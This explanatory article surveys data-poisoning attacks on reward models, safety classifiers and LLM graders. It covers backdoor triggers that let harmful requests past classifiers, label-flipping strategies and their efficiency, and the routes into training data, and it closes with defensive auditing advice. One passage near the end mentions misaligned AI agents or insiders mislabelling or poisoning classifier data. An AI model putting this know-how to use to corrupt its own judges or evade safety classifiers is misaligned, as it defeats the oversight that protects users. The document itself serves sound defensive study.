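# Poisoned Training Data in Reward Models and Safety Classifiers

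## What reward models and safety classifiers are, and what poisoning them means

Companies that build large language models use other models to do much of the work of judging them. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, a safety classifier blocks harmful requests and replies, and a language model acting as a grader compares one system's answers with another's. All three can be called judges. Every judge learns from data, and poisoning a judge means deliberately changing or adding training data so that it makes errors the attacker wants.

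Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, added 128 poisoned examples to the training data of an internal Anthropic classifier for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The poisoned classifier did about as well as a clean one on standard sets of jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around safeguards. But it let through all 100 harmful test requests when they began with a secret phrase.

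That result came from a single training run. On a smaller open model, they ran every setting three times. The secret phrase worked just as reliably, but in some settings the classifier also became worse at stopping other jailbreaks, which testers could notice.

### Reward models

Each training example for a reward model is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the better answer. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, and train the model until the better answers tend to get higher numbers.

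The usual way from comparisons to numbers, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and the chance that answer a beats answer b is a's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as exp(r), where r is the answer's score, gives

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

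where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the log loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

and the label alone decides which answer counts as "better".

Suppose a reward model currently scores answer a at 2.0 and answer b at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, that a is the preferred answer. The loss is about 0.20 if the label correctly favours a, and about 1.70 if someone has reversed it. The gradient on the score gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome opposite the label, so its size is 0.18 for the correct label and 0.82 for the reversed one. The reversed label therefore has about four and a half times as much effect on the gap, and its effect is larger when the model is more confident in the correct answer. Normally, a large number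 of correctly labelled pairs counteracts this effect, so false labels should do the most harm on subjects where such pairs are scarce.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. An inspector therefore can't learn anything from a score of 2.0 on its own.

The reward model then helps to train another model, the policy. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides the process into four stages. Developers fine-tune a language model on sample conversations, collect people's comparisons of pairs of its answers, and train the reward model on those comparisons. In the last stage, the reward model scores the policy's answers without human involvement, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise those scores. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues,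 2024) used a simple version of this stage called Best-of-N, in which the policy writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the top answer goes into the policy's next round of training data. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, including any poisoned ones.

### Safety classifiers

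A safety classifier (also called a guard model or moderation model) learns from individual texts, each labeled safe or unsafe. These texts can be synthetic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers trained on texts that a language model writes from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. Bowers and colleagues used the same approach in their open-model experiments. For each rule, their pipeline produced dangerous and harmless questions that varied in tone and level of expertise. It also produced harmless questions full of pathogen names and laboratory terms, to keep the classifier from treating jargon as a sign of bad intent.

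The classifier outputs a number, and the developer picks a threshold above which a text counts as unsafe. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it passes. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Bowers and colleagues set their threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of about 5,000 harmless questions, most of a kind a biologist might ask. A commercial service can tolerate only a far lower rate. Anthropic's newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month of traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

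The same threshold controls how often a classifier flags harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones, so an attacker who trains it to make one error can also cause the other. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rapid Poison* that nobody can deploy a classifier that keeps flagging harmless requests. The developer may respond by loosening the threshold, which lets more jailbreaks through even though the attacker never taught the classifier to miss any.

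### Model-based graders

A model-based grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that evaluates answers in words or marks. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes point-wise graders, which give one answer a mark such as 3 out of 5, from pair-wise graders, which pick the better of two. The grader may also get a rubric and a reference answer to compare the answers with. The verdict can be ordinary text, but the grader in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) chooses between two answers by comparing the probabilities it assigns to their labels as its next word. In one variant, it writes out its reasoning first.

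Some graders are general-purpose models with a good prompt. They have no grading data to poison, although an attacker could still poison the web text they were trained on. Others are trained further on scored examples, which an attacker could also poison. The boundary between graders and safety classifiers is loose too, and the types differ mostly in the job they do. Llama Guard 4, the classifier in Huang and colleagues' experiments, is itself a language model with 12 billion parameters.

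### Kinds of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It treats tampering with the finished weights as a separate category, model poisoning. It classifies data poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to degrade a model's overall performance. NIST calls these availability attacks. In an early case from 2008, researchers put long runs of ordinary words into spam messages. A filter trained on those messages began to treat legitimate mail as spam, and people switch off filters that do this. Routine accuracy checks usually reveal such attacks.

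A targeted error affects only certain inputs or answers. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies two versions against reward models. In promotion, the attacker tries to make chosen answers score higher than the alternatives, and in demotion, lower. The paper's example of demotion is pushing down vaccine information in a chatbot's replies about an infectious disease. Against a safety classifier, the attacker might want every question about molecular biology flagged, or every question that names a competitor. A targeted error hardly changes overall accuracy unless the test set happens to cover the affected inputs.

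A backdoor is a planted error that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a subject. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in its taxonomy that require control over both the training data and the later input, since the attacker's trigger has to be in that input. Ordinary tests miss the error because they don't contain the trigger. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on such tests, held up in Rando and Tramèr's reward models even when they had poisoned 10% of the training set. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found the same for text classifiers, including one trained on hate speech, with clean accuracy staying around 0.90 at every poison rate from 0.5% to 10%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found the same pattern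 in small image classifiers, though these are very different from reward models. Backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.3 points, while reversed labels with no trigger visibly damaged ordinary performance.

Targeted errors and backdoors overlap when the trigger is a subject, such as a company. "Targeted" is the better word if ordinary users set off the error just by asking about the company, but it is a backdoor if an attacker deliberately adds the trigger to get something past the reward model or classifier.

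Poisoning can also be sorted by method. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) separates attacks that change preference labels from attacks that inject whole new pairs. In label flipping, the first type, the attacker reverses some of the labels but leaves the texts unchanged, as Wu and colleagues did. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected new pairs and left every original pair unchanged.

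Clean-label poisoning is harder to define because people use the term in two senses. For NIST, it means that the attacker has no control over the labels, as when an outside antivirus service labels files that anyone can submit. For someone checking the data, the useful sense is the stricter one, that every label looks correct. An attack can fit the first sense but not the second. Huang and colleagues' attacker could not change any labels, but the pipeline labeled everything arriving by a certain route "unsafe", so harmless texts entered the training set with that label. A reviewer who read those samples could see that the labels were wrong.

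### Errors that look like poisoning

Reward models and safety classifiers can also fail when nobody has tampered with their training data. The most familiar case is a clever input that fools a finished model, which NIST calls evasion. From the outside, evasion looks much like a backdoor, since both depend on something special in the text. One way to tell them apart is to train a second model on data known to be clean. A clever input has a fair chance of fooling the second model too, whereas a planted trigger should have no effect on it. When Rando and Tramèr trained reward models on clean data, adding the trigger to a prompt left the score gaps between answers largely unchanged.

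*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's newer system, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people tried to break the safeguards. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that the system resists jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that it has no backdoors, because, as Bowers and colleagues argue, red-teamers have no obvious way to find a phrase known only to the person who planted it.

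Poisoning more closely resembles honest label noise. People's preferences drift while they label, depend on how the question is framed, and can even be circular, according to *Lecture 8*, from the teaching material for Lambert's book. A reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on clean data agreed with the human label on 73% of test pairs, which is a very good result on that dataset, so even a good model disagrees with more than a quarter of honest labels. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned preferences, since each might be somebody's unusual opinion.

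Careless labelling and poisoning differ in where the errors fall. In the earlier pair, the gap was 1.5 and people had an 82% chance of preferring a. If careless annotators reverse one label in ten at random, the share of labels favouring a drops to about 75%, and a reward model fitted to them would learn a gap of about 1.1, which still ranks a above b. An attacker with the same number of reversals can concentrate them on pairs about one product, where the order may flip while the rest of the model stays as it was. A single label therefore reveals little, and any evidence of poisoning has to come from patterns across many labels.

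Reward hacking happens one step later, when a policy in training finds a feature that the reward model overrates and produces more of it. That feature can be there without anyone having planted it, whereas in poisoning, as Baumgärtner and colleagues put it, an adversary adds the shortcut intentionally. They cite an earlier attack in which reversed preference pairs taught a reward model to prefer longer answers. A preference for length can also arise without an attack, and a widely used grading prompt that Lambert reproduces includes an instruction not to let length influence the grader's judgment. A policy that pads its answers looks the same in both cases, so one has to check the training data to find out whether someone planted the preference.

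### Why attackers would go after the judge

An error in a reward model can affect many of the answers it scores. In the larger of their two datasets, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned pairs to the 349,000 that the reward model learned from. That dataset has 39,000 prompts, and at 32 answers per prompt the reward model produces more than a million scores in each round of training. The attacker doesn't have to write the policy's eventual outputs, because the policy generates the answers and the reward model selects the ones the attacker wanted. This does not always work, and Rando and Tramèr found it surprisingly hard to transfer a backdoor from the reward model to the policy.

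A poisoned safety classifier can repeat its error across requests. Anthropic's newer system screens all traffic with a lightweight first stage and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. This saves a great deal of computing, but the second stage never checks a harmful exchange that the first one misses. An attacker with a working trigger for the first stage could use it on any request for as long as the classifier stayed in service.

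A corrupted grader causes harm indirectly. If it inflates the scores of one company's model, people who use its rankings to choose a model choose badly. Tong and colleagues are mainly concerned with this harm. Developers also use graders instead of people to label preference pairs, and the grader's bias then enters the training data for the next reward model.

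## Finding out who can alter a judge's training data

Protecting a judge starts with tracing its training samples to their sources. Several people and programs usually handle each sample. For example, a user types a question, a language model answers it, the user rates the answer, a script picks the exchange out of the logs, and an engineer merges it with other files. At each step, the defender should write down who could change the sample's text, who could change its label, and who could influence whether it enters the training set and how many times.

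It is easy to overlook who can influence which examples are selected for training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a heart emoji from a user. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, so the researchers oversampled those messages to make up 10% of a million training examples. A user who taps the heart therefore changes the message's label and also greatly raises its odds of entering the training set.

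The table lists the common routes into a judge's training data and what a person at the start of each route can normally change. Companies arrange these routes differently, so defenders can use the entries as a starting point for their own lists.

| Who | Text | Label | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired annotator | Only if annotators also write prompts or answers | Yes | Usually no, since the developer assigns the work |
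| Publisher of a preference dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the developer's own filtering |
| User who votes on answers | The prompt, and indirectly the answer | Yes | Partly |
| Owner or editor of a web page | Yes | Rarely | Partly, through timing and choice of page |
| User who sends harmful prompts | Yes | No, the pipeline sets it | Partly, since the prompt has to get past the classifier |
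| Anyone who can edit a data-writing model's instructions | Yes | Usually | Partly |
| Outside training platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee or AI agent with write access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publisher of the base model | Only in the earlier training | Only in the earlier training | Only in the earlier training |

Tong and colleagues compared levels of access to a grader's data and found that more access generally means a stronger attack. But the columns are less separate than they look, because people who control one can often gain control of another.

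### Annotators, public datasets and votes

*RLHFPoison* (2023), which describes the attack mentioned earlier that taught a reward model to prefer longer answers, stresses the need for preference datasets that developers can trust. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), the attacker is a human annotator who deliberately reverses preference labels. This is realistic because the attacker only has to get hired. The main limit is that annotators can reverse labels only on the pairs they receive. Someone who wants to lower a reward model's scores for one company's products needs enough pairs about that company, so a defender should check whether annotators can pick their own tasks and how many people label each pair.

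The publisher of a public preference dataset can alter any part of it. The people who contributed to it also had some control, and the developer who downloads it may know nothing about those contributors. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that human feedback datasets typically come from people using models "in the wild", which gives an adversary a chance to poison the data.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested what happens when a developer adopts such data. 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers that were negative about AI whenever the subject came up. The policies were trained directly on the pairs, without a reward model. On new prompts, a Pythia model gave the attacker's kind of answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 7%, but both had learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs. The second result is more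 worrying for reward models, because they only rank answers. However, it was measured on pairs the models had trained on, so it is unclear how well the preference would carry over to new ones.

At large companies, users can alter a judge's training data by voting on answers. Han and colleagues tried to filter out votes that rewarded unsafe answers but saw little benefit, so they kept adversarial examples in the training data and relied on a separate safety reward model to balance them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Offline tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days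 after release.

Han and colleagues' results show how a weak pattern in votes can reach a policy, although nobody attacked either system. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to tap it at the end of a conversation. In the policy they trained most heavily on hearts, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some conversations became a string of goodbyes. An attacker with enough accounts could try to create a pattern like this.

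Attackers who can only vote on a model's answers can still get an answer of their choice into its training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that made a model give the attacker's answer part of the time, and upvoted that answer when it appeared. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 43% of attempts, but they tested only the prompting on that model. They trained small open models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, and simulated the other users with a public dataset.

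When 200 of 2,000 training examples were poisoned, Zephyr chose a false claim about an invented animal between 51% and 65% of the time, up from 5%. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%, and it was still 73% when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

These were multiple-choice questions that included the false claim as an option. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model reverted to its old answers, even when 40% of its 5,000 training examples were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to teach, and appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers after only 200 poisoned examples. When they replaced their main training method with direct preference optimisation, the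 results were about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to the main results, but it looks much weaker.

These experiments show that a voter can get a chosen text into preference data with a chosen label, so a defender should assume that voters control both. None of the experiments trained a separate reward model, and how badly one would err after learning from such votes is an open question.

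### Web pages and live traffic

The best-known demonstration that outsiders can alter training data taken from the web is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). It covered ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses with captions or other labels, so each developer who used a list had to download the images again. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone could buy one and put different images at the old addresses. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The researchers bought a few domains to watch the traffic and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

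A domain's new owner controls the images but not the captions, so Carlini and colleagues looked for domains whose captions already suited the attack. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million, or 0.00025% of it, and trained an image model on the result. The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classified their target images as unsafe over 90% of the time. Making the model mistake a chosen image for a particular object was harder, and succeeded 60% of the time. In the table's terms, they couldn't change any labels, but controlling selection let them choose which labels to use.

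An attacker can also exploit timing. Vandalism on Wikipedia often lasts only minutes, but many training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and an edit that is live when the article is copied stays in the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could have got into the snapshot's copies of 6.5% of English articles, ignoring rate limits and bans. They made no edits themselves.

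After researchers alerted the maintainers, six of the ten image datasets adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. Three datasets published later had no such checks. A defender whose data includes web addresses should find out whether anyone checks that the files at those addresses are unchanged.

Live traffic gives outsiders a more direct way into a safety classifier. Developers collect jailbreaks that got past the classifier, have a language model write variants, and retrain on them. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a system broadly like this, in which every threat encountered is used to improve later defences. An attacker can therefore get text into the training data by writing a jailbreak that works. The pipeline labels the text "unsafe" regardless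 of its content, and the variants add more examples like it. In the setup that Huang and colleagues attacked, 18 poisoned jailbreaks were enough to make up about 1% of a 6,000-sample training set.

Some pipelines use another model to label incoming samples, so someone who controls the text may also be able to control the label. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) studies this for malware detectors. An existing classifier labels new files, some of which attackers have altered to look harmless, and a second classifier trains on the result. The damage depends on the fraction of altered files that fool the labeller. Those that fool it enter the training set with the label the attacker wanted, while the rest are labelled correctly and give the defender useful training examples. The same reasoning applies to a language model that labels prompts for a safety classifier,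 so the defender's notes should include how easily a determined person could fool the language model.

### Synthetic data, platforms, staff and base models

When a model writes synthetic training data, people who can edit its instructions have more influence than people who can edit individual samples. If the pipeline prompts the model for a dangerous question and labels every output "unsafe", changing that one instruction alters many texts and may also make their labels wrong. Someone should also be responsible for the selection step. The pipeline behind Bowers and colleagues' open-model experiments ended with a program that removed near-duplicates and favoured variety, and anyone able to change such a program could decide which samples are kept. Even when the data is generated in-house, outsiders can influence it if their texts serve as examples for the generator, as with jailbreaks from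 live traffic.

A developer can also lose control of good data by handing it to someone else for training. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagined a customer who wants a language model to produce less hate speech and uses a dishonest platform for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The platform uses its own classifier to find the customer's preference pairs that contain hate speech, then reverses their labels. It leaves the texts unchanged and serves customers working on other subjects honestly.

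They tried this on 6,192 pairs, about a quarter of which contained hate speech. The resulting reward models' accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell as follows.

| Share of hate-speech pairs reversed | DistilBERT reward model | GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

The customer would probably not notice the smaller drops, since they would have no clean model to compare with. Entezami and Naseh also report that the poisoned reward models gave higher scores to a set of texts containing hate speech. Those scores don't by themselves show that the models rank hate speech above harmless text, because only differences between scores matter and the poisoning may have raised all the scores. A better test would compare the poisoned model's scores for hateful and harmless answers directly.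 A customer could run that test on pairs about the sensitive subject that they had held back from the platform.

Both reward models were small and old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. The route is still plausible, because an attacker could run a platform or tamper with popular open-source training software. Entezami and Naseh note that one such library, TRL, had more than eight million downloads.

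Employees with write access can alter the training data directly. Bowers and colleagues considered a human insider or a misaligned AI that can edit a safety classifier's training data, and found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in their open model. An insider could instead change the code that runs the classifier, but the researchers suggest that poisoning may be easier to hide, because a wrong label is subtle and companies may have no standard process for reviewing data. They recommend restricting internal access to the data.

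AI agents belong on the same list as employees. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, write that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop future ones. In their test, a person working with an automated auditor correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their actions, so the test gives little evidence about whether an audit would catch a careful one. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report mislabelling as one of four failures they observed in frontier models working as autonomous agents. A defender should therefore record which agents can write to the training files and whether a person reviews their changes.

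The last route is to poison the language model that the judge is built from. Someone else usually trained that model, and a developer who downloads it usually can't inspect its training data. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters by putting 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in a downloadable model meant to work as an agent. When the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum needed, chance differences between training runs determined whether the model learned the backdoor, and the training loss didn't show which runs had one. It is less clear how often such a backdoor would survive when a developer turns the model into a judge. Bowers and colleagues leave poisoning of a classifier's base model to future work.

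### Attacks outside the laboratory

The closest documented case involves Gmail's spam filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that spammers made at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to shift what the filter counted as spam, by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked. The spammers wrote the messages and supplied the labels through their reports, and people who vote on chatbot answers have much the same access to training data.

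On its research site Securelist, the security firm Kaspersky describes poisoning as far more dangerous to one of its spam models than cleverly written messages, because spammers can't interact with that model directly. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and then served different images. They found only one, which belonged to a domain reseller showing adverts.

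None of the studies above reports an attacker poisoning a reward model, a language model's safety classifier or a model-based grader that a company had deployed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would leave ordinary test results almost unchanged, and a company that found one might not publish it. The spam case also suggests that attackers will try to poison a classifier once it costs them money and learns from their reports.

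### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a safety classifier to block dangerous chemistry questions, using 30,000 samples. Most are synthetic, and some are variants of jailbreaks from live traffic. The rest come from user appeals. When the classifier blocks a question, the user can click a button to report a mistake, and the pipeline then adds the question to the training set as "safe". A completed worksheet might look like this.

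| | Synthetic questions | Jailbreak variants | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 24,000 | 3,000, from 300 jailbreaks | 3,000 |
| Who has access | Eight employees and one AI agent | Any account holder | Any account holder |
| Text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label | Yes | No, always "unsafe" | Yes, an appeal makes it "safe" |
| Selection | Yes | Only if the jailbreak works | Yes, every appeal enters |
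| Training samples per submission | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Protect | Second | Third | First |

The appeals should come first, even though they supply only a tenth of the data. Any account holder controls the text, label and selection of an appeal, and can use it to get a harmful question marked "safe", which is the dangerous kind of false label. If this classifier were as easy to poison as Bowers and colleagues' open model, about 32 appeals, or roughly 0.1% of the training set, might be enough for a backdoor. The remedy is fairly cheap. A trained employee can decide the label on each appeal, and the company can limit how many samples any one user contributes, as Bursztein recommends for user reports in general.

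The synthetic questions rank second because an insider could do just as much damage, but only nine people and agents could try, and the company knows who they are. If the company keeps no record of who changed which file, or lets the agent commit changes without review, this source could reasonably rank first.

The jailbreak variants come third because outsiders can't choose the label. The obvious risk is that the classifier starts blocking harmless questions, which users would soon complain about, but this source still matters because poisoning it could also let harmful requests through. Thirty poisoned jailbreaks would make up 1% of the training set after the rewriting step, and Huang and colleagues got harmful requests past a classifier at about that poisoning rate, with every poisoned sample labelled "unsafe".

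## Recognising poisoned preference data in a reward model

Poisoning can leave a reward model's overall accuracy almost unchanged, so a defender has to look for narrower signs. These signs depend on whether the attacker flipped labels, added new pairs or used clean-label poisoning.

### Why a flipped label weighs so much

In the earlier example, where the score gap was 1.5, a reversed label pushed about four and a half times as hard as a correct one. The slope of the loss shows how this ratio depends on the margin m, which is the better answer's score minus the worse answer's. With a correct label, the slope is

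d/dm (−log σ(m)) = −(1 − σ(m)).

The minus sign means that training raises the margin, with strength 1 − σ(m). If someone flips the label, the loss becomes −log σ(−m), whose slope is σ(m), so training lowers the margin with that strength instead. The ratio of the two is

σ(m) / (1 − σ(m)) = exp(m),

which grows quickly with the margin.

| Margin | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label | Ratio |
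|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 148 |

At a margin of 3, the model already gives the better answer a 95% chance of being preferred, so a correct label changes the model only slightly. A flipped label on the same pair produces a gradient about twenty times as large.

That factor of twenty compares a flipped label with an honest one. But Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) found in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that the total change a flip causes doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. In the notation above, a flip removes an upward push of 1 − σ(m) and adds a downward push of σ(m), which always add up to 1. Their proof covers direct preference optimisation with a simple kind of policy, and they derive a similar result for reward models whose score is a weighted sum of features.

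In such a model, the effect of a flip depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. Flips do the most damage when these differences all point the same way, for example when every flip makes the longer answer win. Differences that point in many directions partly cancel out. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which no attack with a fixed number of flips can reach its target.

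### What limits a flipped label

The main limit is the correct pairs on the same subject. Suppose honest annotators all prefer one kind of answer and an attacker flips a fraction f of their labels. The two pushes balance when

f · σ(m) = (1 − f) · (1 − σ(m)), which gives σ(m) = 1 − f.

With 5% of the labels flipped, the margin settles at about 2.9 and the ranking is still correct. The flipped labels lose their advantage as the margin shrinks, and the order reverses only if the attacker flips more than half of the labels. Reversing it is easier when honest annotators disagree. If they split 70 to 30, the attacker needs to flip slightly more than 20% of all the labels, as long as the flips all come from the majority. An attacker who can flip only a few labels can reach such shares only on a subject, or a single answer, that appears in few pairs.

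Regularisation penalises moving the model's weights far from their starting point. This makes the model less likely to fit one odd pair. It also keeps margins small, which reduces the flipped label's advantage.

Training for only a few passes over the data has a similar effect. Margins start near zero, where a flipped label changes the model no more than a correct one does, and the model may see each pair only once or twice after that. This isn't reliable protection, though, because the attack in *RLHFPoison* worked on a reward model trained for two passes.

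### Flips that change a general preference

Which labels are flipped can matter much more than how many. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs after flipping up to 5% of the labels, which they chose in different ways. The table gives the results for their 3-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

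| Labels flipped (5% of pairs) | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Chosen at random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by the gap between the two scores | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen for their link to safety | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Choosing pairs by score gap follows from the gradient argument and did a lot of damage, but the damage spread to ordinary chat, where any developer would notice it. Flipping the labels on the pairs most closely linked to safety lowered the safety score more and did not lower the chat score. Shi, Xie and colleagues found these pairs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Flipping about 500 of them, or 0.5% of all the labels, lowered the safety score to 86.9.

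A developer who reports one average over many subjects could miss a drop in the score for one subject. Separate scores for each subject would reveal it, if the developer can compare them with those of an earlier model trained on trusted data.

Some poisoned preferences concern a general property of the answer, such as its length, rather than its subject. *RLHFPoison* tested an attack called RankPoison on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model, using a public safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The attack flipped 5% of the labels so that longer answers would win more often. A clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. This modest change took the model from favouring shorter answers to having no overall preference about length. The share of pairs in which the safer answer scored higher fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%.

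Safety tests would have shown little sign of this attack, but measuring the reward model's preference for longer answers would have revealed it. A defender can compute how often the longer of two answers gets the higher score and compare the figure with the previous reward model's. The same comparison works for other features an attacker might want to promote, such as flattery or mentions of a brand, but someone has to think of the feature first.

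The attack also assumed access to the whole dataset and to a clean reward model that helped choose the labels. When the researchers replaced the clean model with a public moderation model, the length figure rose slightly to 51.5%, but safety accuracy fell to 65.4%. An attacker with less information may therefore leave clearer signs of poisoning.

### Flips that promote or demote one answer

Wu and colleagues tested their promotion attack on the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest, trying to make it beat the others, and their demotion attack on the highest-scoring answer, trying to make it lose. Their attack success rate is the share of comparisons with other answers in which the targeted answer won or lost as intended. On a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, gave both attacks a 100% success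 rate and barely changed test accuracy. They ran this experiment only once because of the computing it required.

Repeated answers help explain this result. The dataset contains a limited set of prompts and answers, so identical answers appear in many pairs, and the attacker could flip the labels on a whole group of copies. Those labels can be a large share of the evidence about one answer, even though they are a tiny share of the dataset.

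Attacks in the other settings needed more labels. For a neural network that learned product preferences from Amazon reviews, flipping 1% of the labels succeeded 60% to 70% of the time, and flipping 5% always succeeded. In two of three simulated robot tasks, promotion worked only slightly more than half the time even with 10% flipped. The 0.3% figure therefore applies to datasets with a lot of repetition. A defender can check for repetition by grouping identical or nearly identical answers and reading each group's labels together. If an answer usually wins in one batch and usually loses in another, someone should find out who labelled the two batches.

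Wu and colleagues also tested three existing defences on the language model:

- removing pairs whose representations look like outliers
- training once, removing the pairs with the highest loss, and training again
- ALIBI, which adds randomness to the labels and then corrects for it

None of them made a significant difference, although ALIBI helped in some of the robot tasks.

Removing high-loss pairs probably failed here because of the repeated answers. The gradient argument seems to support this filter, since a flipped label on a confident pair has a very high loss. But if most of the labels on an answer are false, the model learns to predict them, and the remaining honest labels have high loss instead.

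The same defence did little against *RLHFPoison*, for a different reason. That attack mostly flipped the labels of pairs that a clean model scored as almost equally safe. A flipped label at a margin of 0.2 has a loss of only 0.80, whereas an honest but unusual label at a margin of 3 has a loss of 3.05, so a filter that removes the highest losses removes the honest label first. Removing 5% of the pairs in this way lowered the length figure only from 50.2% to 49.5%, and the policy trained with the filtered reward model gave harmful answers slightly more often.

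### Reaching the same reward function with fewer flips

An attacker may need fewer label flips than a published attack used. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) analyses a reward model that computes a fixed set of features for each answer and learns only how to weight them. In such a model, the labels affect training only through a sum of feature differences, so two sets of flips that change this sum by the same amount produce the same reward function. When a dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, many sets of flips are equivalent, and some need fewer flips than others.

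They applied this to the 5% of labels flipped by RankPoison. On a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, it reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13%, depending on the model. On a dataset of about 161,000 pairs, it reduced them by 20% to 30%, which at best lowered the poison rate from 5% to about 3.5%. On a third dataset of only 3,820 pairs, there was no reduction because the features outnumbered the training pairs.

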